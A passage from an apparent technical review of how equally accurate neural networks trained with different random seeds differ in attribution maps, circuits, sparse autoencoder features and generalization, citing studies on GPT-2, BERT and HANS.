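Two random sets of k features out of d overlap by k/d on average, which is 0.5 for three features out of six, so an overlap of 0.67 is only a little above chance here. The measure also doesn't account for the size of the scores, so a small change in scores can change the set when features are nearly tied for k-th place, much as it can flip a label when two classes are nearly tied.

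### Pools of 100 networks

Apicella and colleagues compared attribution maps within the pools of 100 networks described earlier, where the networks differ in starting weights, data order, dropout pattern or all three. They kept only networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best in the pool, with margins ranging from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They compared two maps only if both networks predicted the same class for the same input, so different predictions cannot explain differences between the maps.

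Besides gradients and occlusion, they used integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Integrated gradients averages a feature's gradient along a straight line from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real input, then multiplies the average by the change in the feature. LRP starts from the output score and divides it among the units in the previous layer according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input.

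The researchers set k to 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of the features. On Waveform, which has 21 features, the top 5% is a single feature. On CIFAR-10, it is about 154 of an image's 3,072 colour values.

On the three tabular datasets, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer important features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. Overlap was also low when everything varied at once. This pattern was similar for all four methods and all values of k. Starting weights were also the main source of ambiguity on these datasets.

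On the two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the source of randomness mattered less. Overlap on these datasets also hardly changed when the researchers included less accurate networks, so a few poor runs are unlikely to have caused the disagreement.

Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features from any starting weights. They also suggest that chance agreement is more likely when the top 10% contains about 307 values, as on CIFAR-10. But the average overlap expected by chance is 10% for any number of features, so this second suggestion does not explain the average overlap.

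The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. The learning rate also differed, at 0.001 for the tabular networks and 0.1 for the image networks. At the lower rate, the tabular networks may have stayed closer to their starting weights, which would make their attribution maps depend more on the random initialization.

Attribution maps from different runs can agree closely when the runs share their hidden layers. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) froze several pre-trained image networks and trained only a small final part of each to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Over ten runs with different seeds and data splits, maps from the same architecture were typically stable, while maps from different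 architectures agreed only weakly. Grad-CAM, one of their main methods, builds its map from the activations of the last convolutional layer. That layer was frozen, so some of the agreement between runs came from their sharing it, and fully retrained networks could agree much less.

### Earlier measurements

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, had already measured how much gradient maps change between retrained networks. The table gives the average top-5 overlap between these maps. As a baseline, they also compared one network's maps for different inputs.

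| Dataset | One network, different inputs | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one training example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Adult (income) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin (drug dose) | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Colon tissue | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

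On the German Credit dataset, two networks trained with different seeds shared an average of only 1.4 of their five most important features. For one applicant, some features counted for the prediction in one network and against the same prediction in the other. A bank that retrains its model could therefore give a rejected applicant different reasons for the same decision.

Black and colleagues do not describe limiting the comparison to inputs with matching predictions. This matters on German Credit, where at least two of the 24 networks disagreed for 57% of test inputs. It matters much less on Seizure, where the figure was 6%, yet the overlap in top-five features between seeds was no higher than between unrelated inputs. That low overlap may exaggerate the difference between runs, because Seizure's features are successive readings of brain activity, and two runs could rely on the same stretch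 of the signal but rank different readings in their top five.

The paper's remedy is a selective ensemble, which trains several networks and returns their most common label only if the majority is large enough to pass a statistical test. With ten networks and two classes, at least nine must agree at the usual 5% significance level. Five networks can never pass, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.25% of the time.

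With ten networks per ensemble, no two ensembles gave conflicting labels on any test input. The ensembles abstained on 3% to 6% of inputs for six of the datasets and on 29% for German Credit. Averaging the networks' gradients roughly doubled the agreement between attribution maps on the main measures.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, took a different approach. They trained a simple classifier to recognise which of two retrained networks had produced a given map, and defined

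consistency = 1 − average of 2 · |classifier accuracy − 0.5|,

where the average runs over pairs of networks. If the classifier can only guess, consistency is 1. If it is right 97.5% of the time, consistency is 0.05. With SHAP, an attribution method described below, consistency was 0.33 for networks that diagnose fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays, and between 0 and 0.07 for five kinds of MNIST network. Support vector machines scored 0.94, probably because their training problem has a single best solution, so retraining hardly changes them.

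Watson and colleagues conclude that deep networks learn different features when retrained. But their consistency score measures how recognisable a network's maps are rather than how much they differ. If one run always gave an unimportant pixel a slightly higher attribution than the other runs did, the classifier could identify that run from this pixel alone. Consistency would then be zero, even if the maps were otherwise identical.

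*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found that tree-based and linear models can rank features very differently when they predict the same class. This is not a retraining study, because the two kinds of model can represent different functions.

### Noise in the explanation method

SHAP scores can change even if nobody retrains the model. To score a feature, SHAP calculates how the output changes when that feature joins a group of other features, and averages over all possible groups. The model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP takes the values of features outside the group from a set of background examples. Most implementations draw these examples at random, and if there are many features, they also sample the groups.

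In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the model's seed and the explainer's seed separately to distinguish this noise from the effect of retraining. They used four tabular datasets and five kinds of model. On the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, with fewer than 1,000 people each, retraining usually changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP on an unchanged model did. On the two large datasets, with about 45,000 people each, rerunning SHAP changed them more. On German Credit, the explainer's seed did not fully control which groups SHAP sampled, so the effect attributed to retraining may include some of this noise.

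More training data probably makes retrained models differ less. *Can we Agree?* (2023) found that explanations from different high-performing models became more alike as the sample grew. Noise from SHAP itself doesn't necessarily shrink with more training data, because it depends on how many background examples and groups the explainer uses.

SHAP attributions can vary widely between runs on the same model. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on one trained transformer, with 100 background examples per run. The top feature differed between two runs in 4% of comparisons on German Credit, 6% on Diabetes and 43% on Give Me Some Credit, one of the large datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background examples and 19% with 1,600.

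The scores changed very little, but many features were nearly tied, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident. For one German Credit applicant, the network predicted bad credit with 94% probability, but two SHAP runs had no top-three features in common.

A study that uses SHAP to compare retrained networks therefore also has to rerun SHAP on each network. Watson and colleagues' score is partly protected from SHAP's noise, because noise that varies at random from image to image does not help a classifier recognise a network. But a different background sample could shift all of a network's maps in a similar way, and the classifier might detect that shift.

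Gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP need no random sampling, so with fixed settings they always return the same map for the same network, apart from rounding. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the differences that Apicella and colleagues or Black and colleagues found. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that popular methods often give conflicting explanations of a single model, so comparisons between runs should use the same method for both.

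### What different maps reveal about the networks

Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion depend only on the function a network computes from inputs to scores. If two networks gave a class the same score for every input, these methods would produce identical maps. If the gradients differ at an input, the scores differ at points arbitrarily close to that input. If the occlusion maps differ, the scores differ on the input itself or on a version of it with part covered. The scores can differ in these ways even if the networks predict the same label for every input.

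Two networks with different attribution maps may still compute nearly the same function. Suppose the second network's score equals the first's plus 0.001 · sin(1000x), where x is one of the features. The scores differ by at most 0.001, but their gradients can differ by as much as 1. Occlusion is less sensitive to such small, rapid oscillations because it subtracts one score from another, so its results for the two networks can differ by at most 0.002. Apicella and colleagues found a similar pattern with occlusion and with gradients, so these oscillations alone are unlikely to explain their results.

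Black and colleagues prove that for any two-class classifier, another exists with the same labels and almost arbitrary gradients everywhere except close to the decision boundary. For example, suppose one classifier's score is x₁, and another's is 2 + sin(x₂) when x₁ is positive and −2 + sin(x₂) when x₁ is negative, with a steep transition in between. If both predict "yes" when their score is positive, they give the same labels, but away from the boundary the first score changes only with x₁ and the second only with x₂.

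The two classifiers always predict the same label, because the sine is never large enough to change the sign of the score. Away from the transition, the first classifier's gradient map contains only x₁ and the second's contains only x₂, even though x₁ alone determines the label in both. A gradient map can therefore omit the feature that determines the predicted class. Occlusion would reveal the role of x₁ if the replacement value were on the other side of the boundary.

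Attribution maps can also differ because two features carry the same information. Suppose a bank records both monthly and annual income, and one run uses the monthly figure while another uses the annual one. The two runs' maps differ, but their predictions can be identical for every real applicant. The functions differ only on impossible applications in which one figure changes without the other, and gradients and occlusion both measure the effect of such changes. The predictions would differ in practice only if the two figures stopped matching, for example because the bank started recording one of them incorrectly. Neighbouring pixels in an image are a milder case, since their values are usually similar but not identical.

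LRP can also give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Consider two linear networks that both output x₁. The first passes x₁ through a single hidden unit. The second has hidden units x₁ + x₂ and x₂, and outputs the first minus the second. If both inputs are 1, gradients and occlusion give all the credit to x₁ in both networks. One version of LRP, which passes the score back only through positive contributions, also gives x₁ all the credit in the first network. In the second network, only the unit x₁ + x₂ contributes positively to the output, and the two inputs contribute equally to that unit, so LRP gives each input half the credit.

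Gradients and occlusion can't detect a difference in hidden layers that leaves the network's input-output function unchanged, as in the linear network whose hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant.

Apicella and colleagues therefore don't treat low overlap as conclusive evidence that the networks use different causal mechanisms. Testing for that requires changing components inside each network and measuring the effect on its output.

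## Circuits in networks that are equally accurate

An interchange intervention tests whether chosen components of a network carry the information that determines its answer. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and on a donor input with a different correct answer, then repeats the base run with the chosen components set to their activations from the donor run. If the output switches to the donor's answer, those components carry the information. If it doesn't, at least some of the information passes through other components.

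He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used these interventions to compare networks with equal accuracy. For a set S of components, let μ_S be the share of interventions that produce the donor's answer. The circuit size at a threshold τ is the number of components in the smallest set that exceeds it:

M_τ = min{ |S| : μ_S > τ }.

### Thirty networks that make no mistakes

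The researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. In each intervention, a network reads a three-digit base prefix. The researchers then set some of its units to the values they have after a donor prefix, and the network reads three more digits. Suppose the base prefix is 100, the donor prefix is 110 and the remaining digits are 010. The base sequence, 100010, has two 1s, while the sequence with the donor prefix, 110010, has three. The intervention succeeds if the network answers "odd".

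All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy. There are only 64 six-digit sequences, so any two of these networks have zero churn on all inputs of that length. Yet at a threshold of 0.9, ten networks had a circuit of size two, 19 had one of size three, and one had one of size four.

That threshold is less strict than it looks. In half of the 512 combinations of prefixes and remaining digits, both prefixes have an even number of 1s or both have an odd number, so the intervention would succeed even if it replaced nothing. If it succeeds in all of these cases, it needs to succeed in only 80% of the others to reach 0.9.

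Circuit size also counts units without describing what they do. All of these networks have to store whether the number of 1s so far is odd, but one may store this in two units and another may spread it over three. The different counts therefore show that the networks distribute the information differently, but not that they follow different algorithms.

### Attention heads in GPT-2

He and colleagues also tested language models on sentences like "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the right continuation is Anna, the name that appears only once. The donor sentence repeats Anna instead of Tom, which makes Tom the right answer. The components here are attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, 12 in each of 12 layers.

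The comparison covers OpenAI's original GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. For each model, the researchers tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences. The table shows the highest success rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Circuit size at 0.9 | Circuit size at 0.95 |
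|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

At 0.9, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the five other models needs two. The seed alone cannot explain this difference, because the five models also scale their attention scores differently from GPT-2 small. At 0.95, models that differ only in their seed need two or three heads.

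The seed models look more alike when their heads are compared by layer. In all five, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. The head numbers within those layers differ between models, but heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

### Why the count can jump

Because the head count depends on a threshold, a small difference in success rate can add a head. If the threshold were 0.91 instead of 0.9, GPT-2 small would need four heads, and seeds 49 and 343 would need three.

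Circuit size can also change during training with little or no change in accuracy. In one of the recurrent networks, the best set of three units passed the 0.9 threshold between two saved checkpoints, so the circuit size fell from four to three. Accuracy was 100% at both checkpoints. In one of the seed models, the circuit size at the 0.95 threshold went from two to three and back to two over the last 250,000 of 400,000 training steps, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

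Estimates from a limited sample are unreliable near the threshold. When the best set fell half a percentage point short, a test on 100 sentence pairs wrongly passed some set 38% of the time, and a test on 2,000 pairs did so 16% of the time. He and colleagues designed a test that makes this mistake at most 5% of the time, but the number of interventions it needs grows as the inverse square of the distance to the threshold. Confirming that two heads are enough took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and about 73,000 for seed 343.

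Some differences in circuit size are less sensitive to the threshold. Three Qwen2.5 models name the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. At thresholds of both 0.9 and 0.95, the model with 1.5 billion parameters needs two heads, and the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion need three. But these models differ in size, so they aren't retrained copies of one another.

### One network can contain many circuits

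Two retrained networks may be alike even if a researcher finds one circuit in each and the circuits have little in common, because a single network can contain several circuits that perform the task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 edges, each passing one component's output to a later component. To test a set of edges, they kept those edges and set the contributions of all others to zero.

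Their search minimises

loss = task error + λ₁ · edges kept + λ₂ · ability of the remaining edges to do the task + λ₃ · overlap with circuits found earlier.

On the task with the two names, the search found one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289, and both were 100% accurate. They share only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. When they removed either circuit, the rest of the model was about 46% accurate, slightly worse than guessing. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits with accuracies between 91% and 100% overlapped by 5% to 11%.

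The overlap penalty isn't the main reason for these differences. In 20 searches run without it from different random starts, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit. The circuits still overlapped more than random sets of edges would. Together they used 6,560 different edges, whereas random sets of the same average size would have used about 15,000.

There is also a small common core of three edges, which connect the input to the output through one head in layer 10 and are 86.7% accurate on their own. When the researchers banned all three, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task, but it did once they split the task by the order of the names. In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

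Chen and colleagues explain the variety with a simplified model in which each edge adds a contribution to the final score. There are so many possible subsets of edges that many of them have almost the same sum. If the right name is ahead by a clear margin, small differences between these sums don't change the answer.

Some of the variety among circuits comes from testing only whether they choose the right one of two names. With another search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4% under this test, but by 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

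Comparing circuits across seeds requires a baseline from repeated searches within each network. Without it, a 4% overlap between two networks' circuits would be uninformative, because two circuits in the same network can overlap just as little. The baseline matters less for the counts from He and colleagues, who looked for the smallest successful set of heads rather than accepting whichever circuit a search returned. In each seed model, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed 0.9.

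The two studies also use "circuit" differently. He and colleagues leave the rest of the model running and find the heads that can switch its answer, while Chen and colleagues find edges that can do the task on their own. The layer-10 head in the common core isn't among the three heads that He and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues still consider circuits meaningful, but think a circuit is one of many ways the model can produce an answer.

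Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare many variants of each model instead of two individual circuits. They make the variants by disturbing components outside a known circuit, then check whether a model's hidden layers are closer to those of its own variant or of the other model. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant and 1 if it is closer to its own variant half the time.

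On the task with the two names, pairs of models from the same family scored high, averaging 0.73 for GPT-2 models of different sizes and 0.92 for Pythia models. Pairs from different families averaged only 0.13. This matches earlier circuit studies, but the method uses a circuit to choose which components to disturb, so the score could depend on which of several adequate circuits is used. Sun and Toneva did not compare models that differ only in their seed.

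### Modular addition: a table or a rule

Modular addition offers a simpler example of identical predictions from different mechanisms. It works like adding hours on a clock with p hours, so with p = 5, 2 + 4 is 1. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two systems that give the same probabilities for every pair of numbers. One looks up a separate list of scores for each pair. The other uses a single list for all pairs, with one score for the right answer, another for an answer that is one too high, and so on.

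Suppose someone changes each system to give the answer 2 a higher probability for 2 + 4. This can leave the other 24 pairs in the lookup table unchanged, but in the shared rule it raises the probability of the answer that is one too high for each of the 25 pairs.

Lžičař counts how many independent changes each system permits. A list has p scores, but adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only p − 1 changes per list matter. The table has p² lists and the shared rule has one:

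lookup table: p²(p − 1) changes; shared rule: p − 1 changes.

This gives 100 and 4 for p = 5, and 1,210 and 10 for p = 11. The counts differ even though churn is zero and every probability is the same.

This method cannot show which of the two a trained network has learned. An ordinary network with p = 5 had a count of 100 and a network built to share its scores had a count of 4, both before and after training, so the counts reflect the architecture. They also depend on which changes the researcher allows, which has to be decided in advance. The ordinary network's count fell to 4 when Lžičař considered only changes that affect all pairs alike.

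### The clock and the pizza

Other researchers have looked inside trained networks for the rule they use. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied addition with p = 59. Their networks usually place the numbers around circles, with the number a at the angle w · a, where w = 2πk/p and each circle has its own whole number k. The researchers describe two ways to get from these positions to a score for each possible answer c:

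clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles on a circle, which requires the network to multiply activations. The pizza algorithm uses the direction from the centre to the midpoint between the two numbers, which requires only absolute values. The pizza algorithm fails when the numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre and so has no direction. On a clock face, this happens with both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

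In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In a network with ordinary, learned attention, as the clock formula predicts, the score of the right answer depended much less on the distance between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights can change which algorithm it learns.

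Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, after reanalysing trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published. They grouped the units that use the same circle and examined each group as a whole. In both the "clock" and the "pizza" network, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation within a group, and the activations formed the same disc, as the pizza algorithm would produce. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the clock version does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both networks as following one abstract procedure, although their individual units differ.

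The differences in the output scores remain, so the dispute is partly about how different two networks must be to count as using different algorithms. The dispute also provides little evidence about the effect of random seeds, because the main comparison is between networks with different kinds of attention.

### Sparse autoencoders also depend on the seed

Because networks can spread a feature over many units, researchers often search for features with a sparse autoencoder instead of examining one unit at a time. This is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations x from a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

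x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, and the coefficients z are never negative and mostly zero for any one input. Each direction counts as a feature, and its coefficient measures how strongly the feature is present. There can be many more directions than units in x.

Training the autoencoder also requires a random seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on the same fixed model, which turns text into lists of numbers. They paired features one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

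| Features in each autoencoder | Matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The analysed model never changed, so all of this variation comes from the autoencoders. Before comparing two retrained networks this way, researchers need to measure how much two autoencoders trained on the same network differ, just as comparing SHAP attributions requires rerunning SHAP on each model.

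A larger autoencoder has a smaller share of matching features but many more of them in total. Peng and colleagues also found that about 73% of the features in a 4,096-feature autoencoder had a match in every larger one they trained on the same model. In the larger autoencoders, features that were active on more texts were more likely to have such matches. The researchers suggest that autoencoders find common features reliably and differ mainly on rare ones.

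Features with similar directions don't always have the same effect. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), Karl Li removed a feature found by one sparse autoencoder from a fixed image network, separately removed the matching feature found by another, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. Li counted the effects as the same if the squared difference between them was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. This held for 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs in three experiments, and for none when the second autoencoder's directions were random.

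*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that groups of features are more stable than single features. Two autoencoders may find the same subspace (all the combinations of a group of directions) but divide it into different features.

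## Fine-tuned BERT models: the same test score, different behaviour on new sentences

Suppose every circle is red and every square is blue in both the training and test data. The task is to label each picture "circle" or "square". One network uses the shape and another uses the colour. Both label every test picture correctly, so churn is 0%. On blue circles and red squares, the first network is always right and the second is always wrong, so churn is 100%. If such pictures made up 2% of a test set, churn on that set would be 2%.

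Shape and colour each predict the training labels perfectly, so the training error doesn't favour either cue, and the random seed may determine which one a network uses. A test with blue circles needs only the predicted labels, unlike attribution maps or circuit comparisons, but someone has to guess which cues to separate.

### One hundred runs of BERT

BERT, a language model from Google, first learns from a large amount of unlabelled text (pre-training). Further training on labelled examples (fine-tuning) then adapts it to a task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. All runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final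 classifier and the order of the training examples.

The new inputs came from HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is word overlap, which means answering "entailment" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This often works on MNLI, where entailed pairs tend to share many words. It fails on this HANS pair:

- The doctor visited the lawyer.
- The lawyer visited the doctor.

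The words are identical, but the first sentence doesn't imply the second. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50%.

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, full word overlap, entailment | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, full word overlap, no entailment | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| of these: subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
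| of these: with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| of these: passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

McCoy and colleagues tested the models on MNLI's development set because the official test labels are not public. They found that two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, so churn was 6.9%, or about a fifth of the maximum that the error rates allow. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526. Some runs were right and others wrong on the remaining 28%, so ambiguity was at least 28%.

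BERT is a less extreme case than the circles and squares, because the runs already disagree a little on ordinary sentences. The overlap shortcut causes some errors on those sentences too. In one of the 526 pairs that every run got wrong, the second sentence reuses the words of the first but swaps the names of two animals. Such pairs are too rare in MNLI to affect the score much.

The paper doesn't report churn on HANS, but the churn between the two most extreme runs follows from their accuracies. On the swapped sentences, one run was never right and another was right 66% of the time. Because there are only two labels, these runs must have disagreed on 66% of the sentence pairs. Most pairs of runs were closer in accuracy, since the standard deviation was 17 percentage points. On passive sentences, almost every run was wrong almost every time, so the seed made little difference.

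### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. They distinguish this from training data in which a wrong cue predicts the label. For example, surgeons often draw ink marks around suspicious moles, and a network can use the ink to recognise cancer. Every run should then learn to rely on the ink, whereas with an underspecified procedure some runs learn to rely on a wrong cue and others don't.

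In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested both on altered ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

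| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied over 20 times as much between ResNet-50 runs on pixelated images as on ordinary images. A run's ImageNet score was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered images.

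Churn between ResNet-50 runs was 16.0% on ImageNet and 50.9% on ObjectNet, but the networks also made far more mistakes on ObjectNet. Churn was 0.66 times the error rate on ImageNet and 0.69 times on ObjectNet, so higher churn alone is weak evidence that the runs use different features. The spread in accuracy on pixelated images is better evidence, because it means some runs classify them more accurately than others.

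McCoy and colleagues had suspected that BERT would vary even more if the pre-training were also repeated. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. HANS accuracy depended on both the pre-training seed and the fine-tuning seed. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was only 0.07, so picking the run with the best MNLI score would hardly help on HANS.

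### Two groups of BERT runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the loss barrier between each pair of the same 100 BERT runs. The loss barrier is the rise in loss when two models' weights are mixed. The runs fell into two groups, with higher barriers between the groups than within them.

| | Larger group (88 runs) | Smaller group (12 runs) |
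|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, full word overlap, no entailment | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The smaller group mostly ignored word order, but these runs tended to do better on another kind of HANS pair, in which the second sentence is a complete clause of the first. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept". To wrongly infer the second sentence through this shortcut, a model has to recognise the clause as a unit, which is less likely if it ignores sentence structure. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the groups follow different strategies, only one of which is sensitive to syntax.

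Group membership accounts for slightly less than a third of the variance in accuracy on the overlap pairs across all 100 runs. Within the larger group alone, the standard deviation was 11 points. The groups' MNLI scores also differ, by only half a point. That is 2.5 times the larger group's standard deviation on MNLI, whereas the gap on HANS is 1.9 times that group's standard deviation on HANS. The ordinary test score therefore does differ slightly between the groups, but nobody would notice this from one or two runs.

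Juneja and colleagues also found two groups on a second task, recognising whether two questions mean the same thing. The groups' average scores on the diagnostic set were 0.436 and 0.424, a small difference for two supposedly distinct strategies.

### Sampling noise

On CIFAR-10, Jordan traced most of the variation in test accuracy to the limited size of the test set. Test set size can't explain the HANS results. HANS has 1,000 pairs with swapped subjects and objects. If runs got each pair right or wrong independently, with an average accuracy of 19%, the standard deviation would be at most √(0.19 × 0.81/1000), or 1.2 points, but the measured value was 17 points. A similar calculation for the pixelated images gives at most 0.2 points, and the measured value was 2.4.

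Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain where the extra variation comes from. Let c_i be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 otherwise. Then, over many runs,

variance of accuracy = (Σ Var(c_i) + Σ Cov(c_i, c_j)) / n²,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different examples. The first sum is the noise from single examples, and the second is large if many examples flip together. On HANS and similar sets, the second sum dominates. HANS fills a small number of sentence patterns with different words, so a run that gets one swapped pair wrong will probably get most of the others wrong too. A range from 0% to 66% is therefore real, but it may come from a single difference in how the runs treat one pattern rather than from hundreds of separate differences.

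On small ordinary test sets, noise is a better explanation for the differences in scores between seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 (a standard deviation of 3.6 points) over five seeds on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. COPA's validation set has only 100 questions, and at a 25% error rate, Jordan's formula predicts a standard deviation of 3.5 points from chance alone.

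Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but most of that variation came from the limited size of the test set. On an unlimited test set, the standard deviation would have been about 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its runs really were worse than others, even on ordinary data.

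### A shifted threshold

A more serious objection is that the runs may have learned the same features and differ only in how readily they predict "entailment". Suppose one run gives every swapped pair an entailment probability of 0.52 and another gives 0.48. The first gets every pair wrong and the second gets every pair right, although the two networks are almost the same.

Some evidence supports this. Juneja and colleagues found that runs with higher accuracy on the non-entailed pairs of a given type tended to have lower accuracy on the entailed pairs of that type, as one would expect if some runs were more reluctant to answer "entailment". But that reluctance should improve accuracy on both the swapped sentences and the "If the artist slept" sentences. The runs in the smaller group did worse on the swapped sentences and tended to do better on the "If the artist slept" sentences, which a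 single shared threshold for answering "entailment" can't explain.

On HANS, a model that uses only word overlap must give the same answer to every pair with full overlap, so its accuracies on entailed and non-entailed pairs add up to 100%. The run with 55% on the non-entailed pairs had at least 93% on the entailed ones, so it must have used something else, such as word order. The run with 5% on the non-entailed pairs had at most 98% on the entailed ones. It may have ignored word order, or it may have detected it and still predicted "entailment" almost every time. To tell these apart, one would have to check whether that run gave entailed pairs higher entailment probabilities than non-entailed ones.

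*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) used stitching and CKA to compare the hidden layers of BERT runs that did well on HANS with those of runs that did badly. These comparisons distinguished the two groups using MNLI sentences alone. This suggests that the groups differ in more than their final threshold, since changing only the threshold would have left the hidden layers the same.

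### Copying the hidden layer

The best evidence that hidden layers can cause such differences comes from an experiment that changed those layers. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained 278 small language models that differed only in their seeds. The training text consisted of geometric statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them. Cities appeared only as codes, so the models had to infer their locations from these statements.

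Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from both regions. Although the models' pre-training losses were within 5% of one another, their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Models that failed on these questions did as well as the successful models on questions that didn't mix regions.

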